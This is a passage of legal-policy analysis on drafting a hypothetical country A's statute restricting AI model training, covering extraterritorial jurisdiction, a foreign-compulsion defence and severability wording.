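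A civil case might be easier. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a statute that let American courts hear suits against two Palestinian bodies over attacks that injured Americans abroad. The statute applied if they paid the attackers or their families, or carried on certain activities in the United States. The Court did not decide how far Congress could extend jurisdiction over defendants with weaker links to the country.

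The defence in clause 4 is modelled on the employment law, which excuses an employer when foreign law requires the discrimination. Clause 4 would excuse a technician whom B orders to keep the chips running, but not a developer that lobbied B for the order. It does not apply to (a), because a person in A is not under B's control, or to (d), because B cannot normally require anyone to sell a model in A.

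### If a court strikes out part of the statute

A severability clause directs a court to keep the valid parts of a law if it strikes out others. New York's version preserves the remaining sections and sentences. California's also preserves the remaining "applications", which is more useful for a law that reaches abroad. A court might find that paragraph (e) is valid against someone who trained a model to attack A's hospitals but not against a company with a commercial licence from B. Under the California wording, A could still enforce the paragraph against the person who trained the model.

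A's legislature should still consider whether it wants every combination of paragraphs that a court might leave in force. If a court struck out only (d), foreign companies could again sell A's customers models that A's own companies may not train. A could require the agency to review the licensing rules within a month of such a ruling. It should not make the whole ban lapse automatically, because the developer could then make its training run legal by defeating (d) alone.
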